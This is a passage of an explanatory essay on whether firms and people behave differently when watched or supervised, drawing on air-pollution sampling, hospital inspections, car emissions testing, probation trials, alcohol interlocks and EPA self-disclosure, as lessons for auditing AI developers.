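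Silicon Valley Bank has the same limitation as evidence because it was not chosen at random from all the banks with a rating of 2. Cole and Gunther's study is more useful for judging bank examinations in general because it included the 9,636 banks that survived. If one of the few AI developers causes a disaster after a clean audit, people will probably argue about it for years but learn very little from it about how often such audits are wrong.

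## How firms behave when they are watched only part of the time

Inspection findings describe how a company behaved on the days when inspectors were there. To learn how it behaved on other days, a researcher needs separate measurements that cover both inspected and uninspected days, such as satellite readings or death records. A company's observation gap is the difference between its conduct when watched and when unwatched. Of two hypothetical developers, Steady would have a gap of 5 percentage points and Watchful a gap of 59.

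Comparing a company's conduct when it is watched with its conduct when it is not is a cleaner test of how it responds to monitoring than comparing it with other companies. Its managers, equipment and finances barely change from one day to the next, so they can't be the reason if its conduct improves whenever inspectors arrive and slips back when they leave.

Comparing watched and unwatched periods works only if the timing of the observation is unrelated to the company's conduct. Inspectors who come after a complaint will tend to see a company when it is behaving worse than usual. The best evidence therefore comes from inspections that follow a fixed calendar or happen more or less at random.

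### Air pollution every sixth day

The EPA uses readings from local monitors to decide whether each US county meets national limits on particles in the air. To save money, many sites sample only every sixth day, which costs roughly $21,000 a year instead of $41,000 for daily sampling. The EPA publishes the sampling dates before the year begins.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared particle pollution on sampling days with pollution on the five days in between, at 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. It used separate measurements from a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning. The satellite measures how much sunlight particles in the air block over each 10 km by 10 km square.

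At sites that sampled every sixth day, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a difference about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Hardly anything except the sampling calendar follows a six-day cycle, so the calendar is the likely cause. Zou also found no gap where nobody could gain from one, either at sites that sampled every day or at more than 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants, which mostly follow the same calendar but have no legal limit attached. When a six-day monitor closed, the gap around it disappeared. Pollution rose on the former sampling days and barely changed on the others, which suggests that people had been briefly cutting pollution when the monitor was running, rather than moving it to the days in between.

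The gap varied with recent pollution. It exceeded 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and there was no detectable gap when the level had been far below it.

The satellite data do not show who was responding. The EPA's penalties fall on counties and states as well as factories, and factories don't usually have last month's readings, so Zou suspects that local governments coordinated some of the cuts. Records from 346 cities and other areas support this. Local agencies were 10% more likely on sampling days to issue "Action Day" warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy. However, the increase amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so warnings probably explain only part of the pollution gap.

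The type of local industry may explain some of the rest. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which run at about 60% of capacity, so they can shift production between days. Shifting production would be expensive for coal power plants, which often run around the clock.

The study offers strong evidence that someone responded to the sampling schedule, but it can't show why. An official who issued a warning on a sampling day may have wanted to protect the county's record, residents' health or both. The 1.6% is an average for all the air above a place, not a measure of how often any company broke a rule. Because it includes particles from sources that never responded, those that did cut back may have cut by much more.

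### Hospitals during inspection week

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, inspects each one for about a week every 18 to 36 months. It doesn't announce these visits, but staff know once one has begun, according to a commentary from AcademyHealth. A hospital that loses its accreditation may have to close.

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before or after. It covered admissions to 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 under Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people.

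| Patients who died within 30 days of admission | Inspection weeks | Other weeks | Difference after adjusting for patients' characteristics (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.03% | 7.21% | 0.12 percentage points (0.01 to 0.22) |
| Major teaching hospitals | 5.93% | 6.41% | 0.38 percentage points (0.03 to 0.74) |

The adjusted difference for all hospitals is about one death for every 800 admissions. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the true effect could be very small. But chance is an unlikely explanation, because when the researchers randomly shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, the fall in mortality was larger with the real dates than in 99.5% of the shuffles.

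Jena had thought the visits might do harm by distracting staff. He calls an inspection "an enormous fire drill" in Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017). A hospital can't fake a patient's survival as easily as it can tidy its paperwork, so the care itself probably improved.

Nobody knows why fewer patients died during inspection weeks. Length of stay, *Clostridium difficile* infections and deaths from cardiac arrest in hospital showed no significant change. Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* reports that the researchers want further work on which changes in behaviour saved lives. Without that, the study reveals little about motive. Doctors may have feared criticism, or they may have concentrated better because colleagues interrupted them less. Neither explanation would mean that the hospitals were breaking rules in ordinary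 weeks.

### Cars built for the test

Carmakers know exactly how regulators will test their products. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) describes the European test, in which a driver took a car through a fixed series of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on the fuel consumption measured in the test. The EU then announced limits on average carbon emissions, with heavy fines, and several countries tied car taxes to the same test.

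Reynaert and Sallee compared the official figures with 24 million fuel purchases by 266,000 Dutch drivers, mostly of company cars. Cars released in the late 1990s used about 12% more fuel on the road than in the test, and cars released in 2014 used almost 55% more. About 65% of the improvement recorded in the test since the new policies began did not occur on the road. The gap grew at every carmaker they examined. It still grew by 34 to 46 percentage points when they adjusted in various ways for changes in car models, driving conditions, car age and errors in drivers' mileage reports.

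The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2017), a non-governmental research group, combined data on about 1.1 million vehicles from several countries and found that the gap between official and real-world carbon emissions had risen from 9% to 42%. Company-car drivers may drive less economically than people who pay for their own fuel, but that can't fully explain the gap, which was 45% for company cars and 39% for private ones.

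Carmakers paid for the facilities that ran the tests, and the rules did not expressly prohibit them from submitting modified cars. Firms taped over seams, removed side mirrors and over-inflated tyres. A carmaker could therefore have a large observation gap and a clean record without breaking any rule. However, Reynaert and Sallee only infer from the timing that carmakers tuned their cars to the tests; they did not observe the tests themselves.

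The growth of the gap is better evidence of evasion than its size, since a gap of 12% existed before there were any limits to evade. A test can also be unrealistic for reasons unrelated to the carmaker's conduct. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, puts the gap for plug-in hybrids under Europe's newer test at around 300% and expects it to fall to about 200% in 2027 because regulators are changing the assumed share of driving that uses electricity.

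Volkswagen went beyond exploiting loose rules and installed software in some of its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the full pollution controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that the company admitted installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles.

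More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because the cars would have switched on their emissions controls each time. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, questioned the cars' emissions on the road after an independent analysis in 2014. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) then investigated. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after the two agencies demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

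The Volkswagen case also provides unusually direct evidence of intent, because software that detects a test has to be written deliberately, whereas an engineer who skips a step when no inspector is present may have forgotten it.

### When an inspection is really a surprise

Many inspections are harder to predict than the air monitoring, which followed a public calendar, or the car tests, which followed a published procedure. Stafford (2013), in *How predictable are environmental compliance inspections?*, used detailed records of past inspections to try to predict visits to US hazardous-waste facilities. Even the model she judged best could not accurately predict when most visits would happen. A company may have less data than a researcher, but it may also hear from a neighbour that inspectors are in town.

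Inspections can also stop being a surprise once the inspector reaches the building. In Las Vegas, health inspectors often check a few restaurants in the same casino or shopping mall during one unannounced visit. The first restaurant has almost no warning, while the others may hear that an inspector has arrived. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) compares the two situations using 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants.

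Restaurants that were inspected first received 46% more demerits than those inspected later, partly because the two groups contained different restaurants. When Makofske compared each restaurant with itself and controlled for the inspector and the time of the visit, the difference fell to 21%, or about 6.9 demerits when inspected first and 5.7 when inspected later. Critical violations, which relate directly to food poisoning or injury, were 31% more common when the restaurant was inspected first.

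The difference was concentrated in violations that staff can correct quickly, as one would expect if they were using the warning to fix them. Inspector fatigue is unlikely to explain the difference. Ibanez and Toffel estimate about 3% fewer citations with each successive inspection in a day, which is far too small an effect, and Makofske's own checks also suggest that fatigue was not the cause.

Longer notice seems to have a larger effect. In May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Maricopa County in Arizona began inspecting kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video at prearranged times. Inspectors can miss things on a screen, so Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, tracked five violations that inspectors test for both on site and by video. Video inspections found 53% fewer of these violations than earlier inspections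 had, after adjusting for the trend in on-site inspections elsewhere. The decrease disappeared entirely at the next on-site visit.

The first on-site visit after the video inspections found 28% more violations in total than before the video inspections began. The kitchens had apparently become less careful while they expected easy inspections, even though their results on video were good.

Advance warning undermines an audit more when the company can fix the fault quickly. With a week's notice, an AI developer could complete missing forms and update an access list, but it could hardly build a competent testing team. Auditors can therefore announce a check of the team's skill without learning much less from it, but checks of routine record-keeping need to be unannounced.

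### Cheating or an effort that nobody could keep up

An observation gap may mean that a company deliberately complies only when it is watched, or that it makes an extra effort during inspections that nobody could sustain. A hospital that cancels leave and puts its most senior doctors on the wards for the week of an inspection cannot do so all year, and the care it gives in ordinary weeks may be the best it can sustain.

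The two explanations lead to different forecasts if inspectors stay permanently. A strategic company would keep behaving as well as it did during inspections, while an overstretched one would drift back to its usual level. Extending an inspection from a week to several months would help distinguish the two. The end of a probation period offers a similar test, with monitoring removed instead of extended.

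Results from more frequent monitoring are harder to interpret. Zou found that at sites that sampled the air every third day, pollution differed by less than 0.3% between sampled and unsampled days, which was not statistically significant. People there may have kept pollution down all the time, or they may have given up on temporary cuts because they would have had to make them twice as often as under a six-day schedule. Either would shrink the difference, so a researcher also has to know whether the air was cleaner overall.

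Firms can more easily keep up their better conduct between inspections if it takes little extra money or effort. The Las Vegas restaurants fixed many of their faults within a single visit, so they could probably have avoided them on other days too. Volkswagen's cars already contained the controls that the software turned down. For hospitals, staff rosters would show whether managers had brought in extra people, and a rise in deaths above the usual level after the inspectors left would suggest exhaustion. The Joint Commission wants hospitals to find out what they do differently in inspection weeks and do it all year, according to *Patient mortality drops during inspections* in Becker's Hospital Review. If some hospitals manage this at a normal cost, others will find it harder to argue that it can't be done.

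A gap that grows with the threat of a penalty suggests strategic behavior, as the air pollution gap did when it grew as counties neared the limit. But the behavior can be both strategic and hard to sustain. A town may ask residents to leave their cars at home because a monitor is running, and also be unable to ask them every day.

### What a small gap is worth

If a company behaves equally well when unwatched, that is evidence that it is disposed to comply, provided it knew nobody was watching and had both a reason and an opportunity to do worse. Counties with clean air had no gap between watched and unwatched periods because they had nothing to gain from one. A power plant that runs day and night may have no gap because changing its output would cost too much. In both cases, the lack of a gap is little evidence of a commitment to comply.

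A small gap between a developer's audited and unaudited conduct shows only that its conduct is steady. A developer that skips 40% of its tests whether or not an auditor is present has no gap, and a regulator should expect it to keep skipping them.

Small gaps are also hard to measure. Barnett and colleagues needed about 1.7 million admissions to detect a difference of 0.12 percentage points. An AI developer makes far fewer important safety decisions, though a handful may be enough to reveal a large gap. Suppose investigators later reconstructed 20 decisions that a developer had thought nobody would check, and found that it had complied every time. They could practically rule out a company like Watchful, which complies in only 40% of such cases. But Steady, which complies in 90%, would have a 12% chance of the same result, so the investigators could not confidently tell it from a company that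 never breaks a rule.

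## Conduct during and after probation

During probation, somebody checks a person's conduct for a set period and can punish lapses. The checks or the punishments then stop, so researchers can compare how the same people behave during and after supervision. Most of the evidence concerns new employees, convicted offenders and drink-drivers, who far outnumber AI developers.

As with audits, whether supervision changes average behaviour while it lasts is a separate question from whether differences between individuals under supervision predict how they behave afterwards. If drink-driving doubles when a programme ends, the programme evidently suppressed it, but the drivers who caused the most trouble during the programme may still be the ones who reoffend.

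### New employees at an Italian bank

In the early 1990s, a large Italian bank could dismiss new staff at will during their first 12 weeks. After that, the law protected them almost completely. In *The effect of employment protection on worker effort*, Ichino and Riphahn (2005) followed 545 men and 313 women whom the bank hired for white-collar jobs between January 1993 and February 1995. They counted the days each person missed through illness in every week of the first year.

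*Absenteeism and employment protection* (Ichino and Riphahn, 2004) reports that the new staff missed 0.68% of their working days during probation and 1.50% afterwards. That is about one day every 29 weeks on probation and one day every 13 weeks once employment protection began.

Absence jumped when probation ended, particularly among men, which fits job protection better than two other possible reasons. New employees may take more time off as they learn what their colleagues tolerate, or as they worry less about impressing their managers, but absence would then rise gradually over the year. The difference also remained when Ichino and Riphahn adjusted for the month of hiring, the employees' characteristics, conditions at their branches and any steady trend over time.

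The bank recorded absences throughout the year, so it could see them as well after week 12 as before, and only the consequences of being absent had changed. If a regulator kept inspecting companies but lost its power to fine them, their conduct might change in a similar way.

Some of the protected employees may have been right to stay at home, since Ichino and Riphahn point out that people who come to work while mildly ill may infect their colleagues or take longer to recover. They also note that keeping absence low for three months is probably easier than doing so indefinitely. The probation figure may therefore overstate how well the staff would have behaved if the bank could always have dismissed them.

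The same article also compares different groups of workers in Germany and Italy. German public employees who were almost impossible to dismiss missed about 5.8% of their working days, compared with 4.2% for private-sector workers. In Italy, where small firms could dismiss people more cheaply, workers in larger firms missed 2.7% of their working days, compared with 1.6% in small firms. These figures are adjusted for age, health and occupation, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The bank study is stronger evidence because it followed the same people.

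A manager cannot use these averages to identify which new employees will often be absent later, and the probation record might not help much either. An absence rate of 0.68% over 60 working days comes to 0.4 days per person, so at least 59% of the new staff must have had no absences. Their attendance records would have been identical when the bank decided whether to keep them.

### Intensive supervision

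In the late 1980s many US states tried to reduce crime by supervising offenders more closely in the community. RAND, a research organisation, tested the idea between 1986 and 1991 in 14 programmes across nine states, with about 2,000 adults who had no current conviction for a violent crime. Researchers assigned each person at random to intensive supervision or to another sanction, usually ordinary probation or parole (Petersilia and Turner, 1993, *Evaluating Intensive Supervision Probation/Parole*). People under intensive supervision met their officers 5.8 times a month on average, compared with 1.6 times under ordinary supervision, and had more unannounced drug tests.

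| Outcome within one year | Intensive supervision | Ordinary supervision |
|---|---|---|
| At least one arrest | 37% | 33% |
| At least one technical violation | 65% | 38% |
| Return to prison | 24% | 15% |

A technical violation is a breach of the conditions of supervision, such as missing a curfew or failing a drug test, and is not necessarily a crime. The averages are not strictly comparable, because those for arrests and technical violations under ordinary supervision cover only the eight sites where the comparison group received it. Comparisons within a single site avoid this problem. In Houston, arrest rates were similar, at 44% for the intensive group and 40% for the ordinary group, but 81% of the intensive group had a technical violation, compared with 33% of the ordinary group. The state sent 21% of the intensive group and 4% of the ordinary group back to prison for technical violations.

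Closer supervision can produce figures like these without any change in conduct. Suppose a man on probation uses drugs often enough that any random test has a 10% chance of being positive. With six tests a year, he has a 47% chance of at least one positive result. With 24 tests a year, the chance is 92%, even though his drug use is the same. Intensive supervision also adds conditions, such as curfews, so there are more rules to break.

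Arrests depend on detection too, though less directly. If closer supervision made officials a third more likely to catch an offender, the 37% arrest rate would correspond to about 28% under ordinary supervision, so the programmes could have reduced crime without reducing arrests. Petersilia and Turner raise this possibility but could not test it. Participants they interviewed in Contra Costa County, California, believed they were more likely to be caught than people on routine probation, especially for drug violations.

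Sites with more supervision did not tend to have fewer arrests, although we might expect that if supervision deterred crime. Officers in Macon, Georgia, met participants 16.1 times a month and officers in Seattle 3.4 times, yet 42% of participants in Macon were arrested and 46% in Seattle. The programmes differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. In Ventura County, California, a smaller share of the intensive group was arrested, 32% against 53%, but one favourable result among 14 sites could be luck.

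Petersilia and Turner found that people in California and Texas who committed technical violations were no more likely to be arrested for new crimes than people who did not. That would make much of the supervision record irrelevant to public safety. However, someone imprisoned for a technical violation cannot commit a new crime in the community while in prison, which would hide part of any connection between violations and new crimes.

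Participation in counselling, work, restitution or community service was associated with 10% to 20% less reoffending at the same sites. Nobody assigned people to these activities at random, so those who joined may already have been more willing to change. This seriously weakens the claim that the activities reduced crime, but participation can still serve as a predictor as long as it stays voluntary. If a judge ordered everyone to attend, attendance would no longer distinguish people who were willing to change from those who weren't.

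### Swift and certain sanctions

Ordinary probation often lets several violations pass and then punishes one severely. HOPE, a programme in Hawaii, instead responded to every violation immediately, usually with a few days in jail. In early results covering one year, 21% of HOPE probationers were arrested, compared with 47% of a control group, and 13% used drugs, compared with 46%, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Hawaii HOPE Program Outcomes*.

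The US Justice Department then paid for a larger test in one county each in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Researchers randomly assigned 743 people to HOPE and 761 to probation as usual. According to CrimeSolutions, the department's catalogue of evaluated programmes, a judge first warned HOPE probationers what would happen if they broke a rule. They telephoned a hotline every day to learn whether they had to take a drug test. The programme tested them about four to eight times a month at first and, after several clean tests, less often but at least monthly.

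*Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016) did not replicate the Hawaiian result. It found no significant reduction in arrests overall, although drug-related arrests fell at one site. Courts revoked probation sooner under HOPE at two sites and later at another. Poor delivery is unlikely to explain the failure to replicate, since the researchers rated implementation as very good to excellent. CrimeSolutions gives inconsistent results for new convictions. Its summary reports no significant difference, but its detailed results list a significant one, with 0.50 new convictions per person under HOPE and 0.3 under ordinary probation.

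HOPE probationers were less likely than the comparison group to test positive for drugs after 12 months, but they had more recorded violations. If both findings are right, their records were worse even though they used drugs less. The drug result is less certain, because it comes from only 149 people who gave an interview and agreed to a mouth swab. But the swab is the better measure of conduct, because both groups took the same test, whereas HOPE officers had more opportunities to record a violation.

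The first year of intensive supervision and the HOPE trial mainly show how people behave while officials can still punish them. Researchers need a detailed record and a clear end date to learn whether a supervision record predicts conduct after that power ends. They have both for drink-drivers whose cars are fitted with breath-testing devices.

### Alcohol interlocks

An alcohol ignition interlock is a breath tester connected to a car's ignition. The car will not start if the driver's reading is above a set limit. Courts and licensing authorities require convicted drink-drivers to use an interlock for some months, or offer it as a way to regain their licences.

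Willis, Lybrand and Bellamy (2004), in *Alcohol ignition interlock programmes for reducing drink driving recidivism*, reviewed the trials for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical and health evidence. They concluded that the programmes appear to reduce reoffending while the device is in the car, but they found no evidence of any benefit after its removal in either the one randomised trial or the other controlled trials. Voas, Tippetts and colleagues, in *Mandating Treatment Based on Interlock Performance*, state more firmly that the reduction does not continue after the device is removed.

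A low offending rate during the programme is therefore a poor predictor of offending in the years that follow. The device works mainly by removing the opportunity to offend, since a driver who has been drinking cannot start a car fitted with it, whatever he thinks about drink-driving.

The device also logs every test, including the failures. Marques and colleagues compared the logs of 2,273 offenders with their later convictions in *Comparative and Joint Prediction of DUI Recidivism from Alcohol Ignition Interlock* (2003). Drivers took a median of about eight tests a day. The share of tests a driver failed was the best predictor of reoffending after the device was removed, better than earlier driving records or the drivers' answers about themselves.

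A single failed test did little to predict reoffending. In the first five months, 69% of drivers failed at least one test, but only 9% had a new conviction in up to four years after removal. Even if all of those reoffenders had failed a test, they would make up only 13% of the drivers who did. At eight tests a day, five months produces about 1,200 results per driver. The proportion of failures distinguishes a driver who fails on one morning from one who fails every weekend, whereas counting anyone with a failure as a violator groups them together.

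A hypothetical group of 1,000 drivers shows how the average can mislead even when the log is informative. As in the real study, 9% of the drivers reoffend after removal.

| Drivers | Number | Share of tests failed | New conviction while the device is fitted | New conviction after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail often | 200 | 4% | 2% | 25% |
| Fail rarely | 800 | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | about 1% | 1.2% | 9% |

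A forecast based on the 1.2% conviction rate during the programme would have been 12 later offenders, but there were 90. The programme still produced useful information, because drivers who often failed tests were five times as likely to reoffend as the others. Convictions during the programme would have been little help in finding these drivers, since only 12 drivers had one and eight of them were in the lower-risk group. The log is more informative because it counts attempts that the device stopped.

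A failed breath test has two advantages as a predictor over the technical violations in the RAND trials. First, it measures nearly the same behaviour as the later offence, getting into a car to drive after drinking, whereas a missed appointment is only loosely connected with burglary. Second, the driver knows that the device will record a failure and that the car won't start. Someone who still fails repeatedly either cannot judge how much he has drunk or finds it hard to stop drinking, and both problems are likely to continue after the device is removed.

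The pattern of test results can help predict reoffending beyond the proportion of tests failed. Marques, Tippetts and Voas, in *During alcohol interlock use, elevated BACs in morning or declining vehicle use*, studied logs from Alberta, Canada, where the average device recorded more than 2,300 tests over nine months. High morning readings and declining use of the car both predicted reoffending. A morning failure may reflect heavy drinking the night before. A driver who uses the monitored car less may have given up driving, but he may also have started borrowing another car. If so, a fall in monitored activity is a warning sign even when he passes every recorded test.

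These studies rely on convictions, which miss drink-drivers whom the police never stop. The 2,273 offenders had also used the interlock to regain full driving privileges, so the results may not apply to people who refused the device or drove without a licence. Voas and colleagues report evidence that requiring treatment for drivers with poor interlock records is effective. Successful treatment prevents some of the offences that a poor record would have predicted, which makes the log look less accurate, as the engineers' repairs did for the flagged plants in the earlier example.

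### Who gets released early

Courts sometimes end supervision early for people who have behaved well. A regulator faces the same decision when a company with a clean record asks for fewer inspections. Under US federal law, a court may end supervision in a felony case after one year if the offender's conduct and the interest of justice warrant it. Baber and Johnson (2013), in *Early Termination of Supervision*, compared people whose supervision ended early with a matched group who served their full terms.

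Within three years of leaving supervision, 10.2% of the early group and 19.2% of the full-term group had a new arrest, according to U.S. Courts' *Early Termination of Supervision Cost-Effective and Safe* (2013). The National Institute of Corrections' page on *Early Termination of Supervision* gives lower figures, 5.9% and 12.2%. The two summaries may count different kinds of arrest. In both, the early group's rate was about half the full-term group's.

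Judges gave early release to people who had done well, so the comparison does not show that early release halved the rate. Matching can balance the two groups only on what researchers can measure, and probation officers usually know things about people that no database contains, such as whether they had left a violent partner or kept a job they disliked.

When the question is prediction, though, the judges' choice is part of what needs testing. If the two groups looked alike on paper and differed mainly in their behavior under supervision, the lower arrest rate suggests that good behavior under supervision helped predict later conduct. But the comparison cannot separate this predictive value from any benefit of release itself, such as people working harder to keep a freedom they had earned.

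The result also applies only to people like those the judges released. A court that wanted to release twice as many would have to include people with less convincing records, and their arrest rate might be closer to 19.2% than to 10.2%. A regulator would run the same risk if it cut inspections for its three most careful companies, saw no harm and extended the policy to everyone. Courts could measure the effect of release directly by choosing at random whom to release from among the people who qualify.

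Parole boards create a related problem for researchers when they use prisoners' conduct to decide when to release them. Suppose a board releases each prisoner as soon as his risk of reoffending falls to 20%. One prisoner behaves well and reaches that point after two years, while another gets into fights and reaches it after five. Both leave prison with a 20% risk. A researcher who followed released prisoners would find no connection between their conduct in prison and later crime, because the board had used that conduct so well in timing their release. If the law had freed both men after two years, the researcher would have seen the connection clearly.

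Parole also changes the conduct that the board is trying to assess. A prisoner who knows that the board will see his disciplinary file has a reason to keep it clean, and one who wants to impress the board may take a course that later helps him find work. A fixed release date removes these incentives, so his behaviour is better evidence of what he is like but may also be worse. Offering longer licences to companies with good records could likewise improve their conduct, but would make those records weaker evidence of what the companies are like.

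### From people to companies

Better detection raises the number of recorded violations for companies just as it does for people on probation, because the number depends on how many violations are detected as well as how many occur. If Illinois auditors obtain better access in their second year than in their first, they will probably find more violations even if developers behave no worse. Comparing findings per item examined would be fairer than comparing totals, just as the proportion of breath tests failed was more useful than whether there had been a single failure.

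The interlock evidence also suggests giving the most weight to findings that resemble the conduct regulators worry about. A late filing is like a missed probation appointment, and nobody should assume that it predicts the release of a dangerous model. An attempt to release a model without finishing its safety tests is a much closer match. Some developers could capture such attempts with software that blocks a release until the test results are complete. Every release would then have complete results, but the log would record which teams kept trying to get around the block.

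However, a driver does not program his own interlock, while a developer would normally build and control its release software, so it could set a lenient limit or delete entries. Its staff could also run the model on a separate internal system, as a driver might borrow a car. A developer also makes only a few major releases a year, while a driver takes thousands of tests in nine months. Everyday events, such as requests for access to model weights, would provide more data, but auditors would have to establish that these events predict anything serious. That would be hard with only a handful of developers to compare, whereas Marques and colleagues had more than 2,000 drivers.

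The results of the supervision trials apply less well to companies. A probation officer can have a person jailed within days, whereas a fine on a company falls on its shareholders, perhaps after the manager responsible has left. However, many people in the RAND and HOPE trials were dependent on drugs, and a company that weighs costs and benefits may respond more readily to the threat of a penalty. If so, supervision would improve companies' conduct more than it improved the participants'. But once the threat was gone, a company's record under supervision would predict its conduct less well than a log predicts the conduct of a driver whose drinking problem persists.

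Unlike a driver, a company can replace the people responsible for its record, and it can keep its controls after supervision ends. A settlement with prosecutors, which works as a kind of corporate probation, may require a company to hire compliance staff and test its own procedures until a set date. The company must then decide whether to keep the staff and continue the tests, and an outsider with access can see what it decides long before the next violation is discovered.

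## Whether companies keep promises made to regulators and prosecutors

A company that has broken the law can often avoid part of the punishment by promising to reform. US regulators waive fines for companies that report their own violations and pledge to police themselves. US prosecutors suspend criminal charges while a company improves its controls, sometimes under a monitor. The monitor is an outsider who is paid by the company and reports to the prosecutors. In both cases, the authorities give up a penalty based on a forecast that the company will behave better.

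### Confessing to the EPA

The EPA's Audit Policy, which began in 1995, is the best-studied promise of the first kind. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) describes its terms. A company must discover a violation through its own checks, report it within 21 days, normally correct it within 60 days and take steps to prevent another. The EPA then reduces or waives the punitive part of the fine and gives a loose assurance that it will not seek criminal prosecution. Violations that caused serious harm or repeat recent ones do not qualify. The company also promises to keep auditing itself. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. The policy remains in use, according to *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

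Companies can't profit by breaking a rule on purpose and then confessing, because the EPA still collects whatever they saved. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) gives the example of a factory that fails to sample its waste for several months. If it confesses, it escapes the punitive fine but pays what the sampling would have cost.

The EPA does not appoint anyone to check that the facility keeps its pledge to continue internal audits, and relies on its ordinary inspections to find out whether the facility is complying.

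### Why a confession can be informative

Almost any company can easily adopt a code of conduct or join a typical voluntary programme, so doing either reveals little about it. Toffel and Short argue that confessing to a violation is a better signal because the company has to pay for internal checks and risks drawing a regulator's attention to everything else it does.

Suppose two factories each find a labelling error, and reporting it would save either one $50,000 in expected fines. One factory is also hiding a broken filter that would cost it $2 million if inspectors found it. If reporting the error raises the chance of an inspection by ten percentage points, it costs this factory $200,000 on average, so the factory will stay silent, while the other, which has nothing more to hide, will report its error.

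But if inspectors reward a confession with fewer visits, confessing can become a sign of worse conduct rather than better. If a confession lowers the chance of an inspection by ten percentage points, the factory with the broken filter gains $250,000 by confessing and the other factory gains only $50,000, so the factory with more to hide has the stronger reason to confess.

EPA staff disagreed about how to treat confessions. A former EPA attorney told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to see them as a "red flag". One inspector said she would be less suspicious of a facility that confessed, while another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others. The agency's formal position was that self-auditing does not replace inspections.

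A company's confession also reveals less about the company if the truth was about to come out anyway. Jennifer Gaskin, editorial director of the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, reviewed nearly two dozen corporate enforcement actions from the past decade to see what counted as timely disclosure. In several of them, a whistleblower, a press report or a parallel investigation had revealed the misconduct before the company did.

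For the same reason, the incident reports that California requires from AI developers are weaker signals than voluntary ones. If a developer publicly disclosed a theft of model weights when it had no duty to report it, it would be taking a risk it could have avoided. That would be good evidence of openness unless a journalist already had the story.

### What happened to pollution after the confession

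Toffel and Short tested whether facilities that confessed and pledged to police themselves later had fewer accidents. They studied facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. Because facilities that confess may differ from others to begin with, Toffel and Short compared each one with facilities that had not confessed, matched by industry and by the numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two preceding years. The matched sample contained 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had confessed. The study followed them from two years before the confession to five years after it.

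They measured accidents by "one-time releases", meaning toxic emissions from events outside normal operations, such as a ruptured tank. This part of the analysis covered only facilities that had to report toxic emissions to the EPA. Careful internal audits should prevent some of these accidents by making sure staff maintain equipment and keep up their training.

| Facilities that confessed | Change in accidental releases | Change in inspections |
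|---|---|---|
| All | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| No citations in the year of the confession or the two years before | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| At least one citation in that time | 7% fewer, not statistically significant | No detectable change |

The changes are relative to similar facilities that did not confess. For the whole group, the improvement is about one fewer release every three years, from an average of 1.7 a year. The two sets of facilities had similar trends before the confessions, so the difference probably did not begin earlier.

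Facilities with poor records may have gained nothing from self-policing, but the evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. Their 7% decline could easily be chance, or it could be a real improvement too small to detect. When Toffel and Short tested the difference between the two groups directly, it fell just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06). The difference in inspections was clearer (p = 0.02).

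The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), kept the main result. According to its abstract, facilities that reported their own violations improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, and regulators inspected them less. The abstract concludes that the lighter enforcement was warranted. It does not mention the difference between facilities with clean and poor records that was central to the 2008 abstract, so the average improvement is the safer finding to rely on.

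The outcome data also have a weakness, because facilities report their own one-time releases. A facility that expects fewer inspections might report less carefully, and its figures would then improve without any change in its conduct. The better compliance in the published version makes underreporting less likely to be the whole explanation, although less frequent inspections also turn up fewer violations.

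The comparison also does not prove that self-policing caused the improvement. A new plant manager who cares about safety might confess to an old violation and also replace the old tanks. As with voluntary counselling in the probation trials, a confession could still help predict a facility's conduct, but it would help less if larger rewards led facilities without such a manager to confess too.

### Confessing to be left alone

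Stafford found a much larger reward for confession. She studied about 631,000 facilities that handled hazardous waste, 325 of which had confessed to an environmental violation in 2001. She estimated that confessing reduced a facility's chance of being inspected in 2002 by about four fifths on average.

| Typical facility | Chance of inspection without a confession | After a confession |
|---|---|---|
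| No detected violations from 1997 to 2001 | 1.57% | 0.12% |
| At least one detected violation | 15.33% | 0.08% |

Facilities with poor records therefore had the most to gain, whereas in the 2008 air pollution study regulators reduced inspections only at facilities with clean records. Waste and air pollution inspectors may respond differently. Stafford also looked at one year instead of five, and she estimated the effect from 325 confessions, using a statistical model that corrects for differences between facilities that confess and those that don't. We can be more confident about the direction of her result than about its size.

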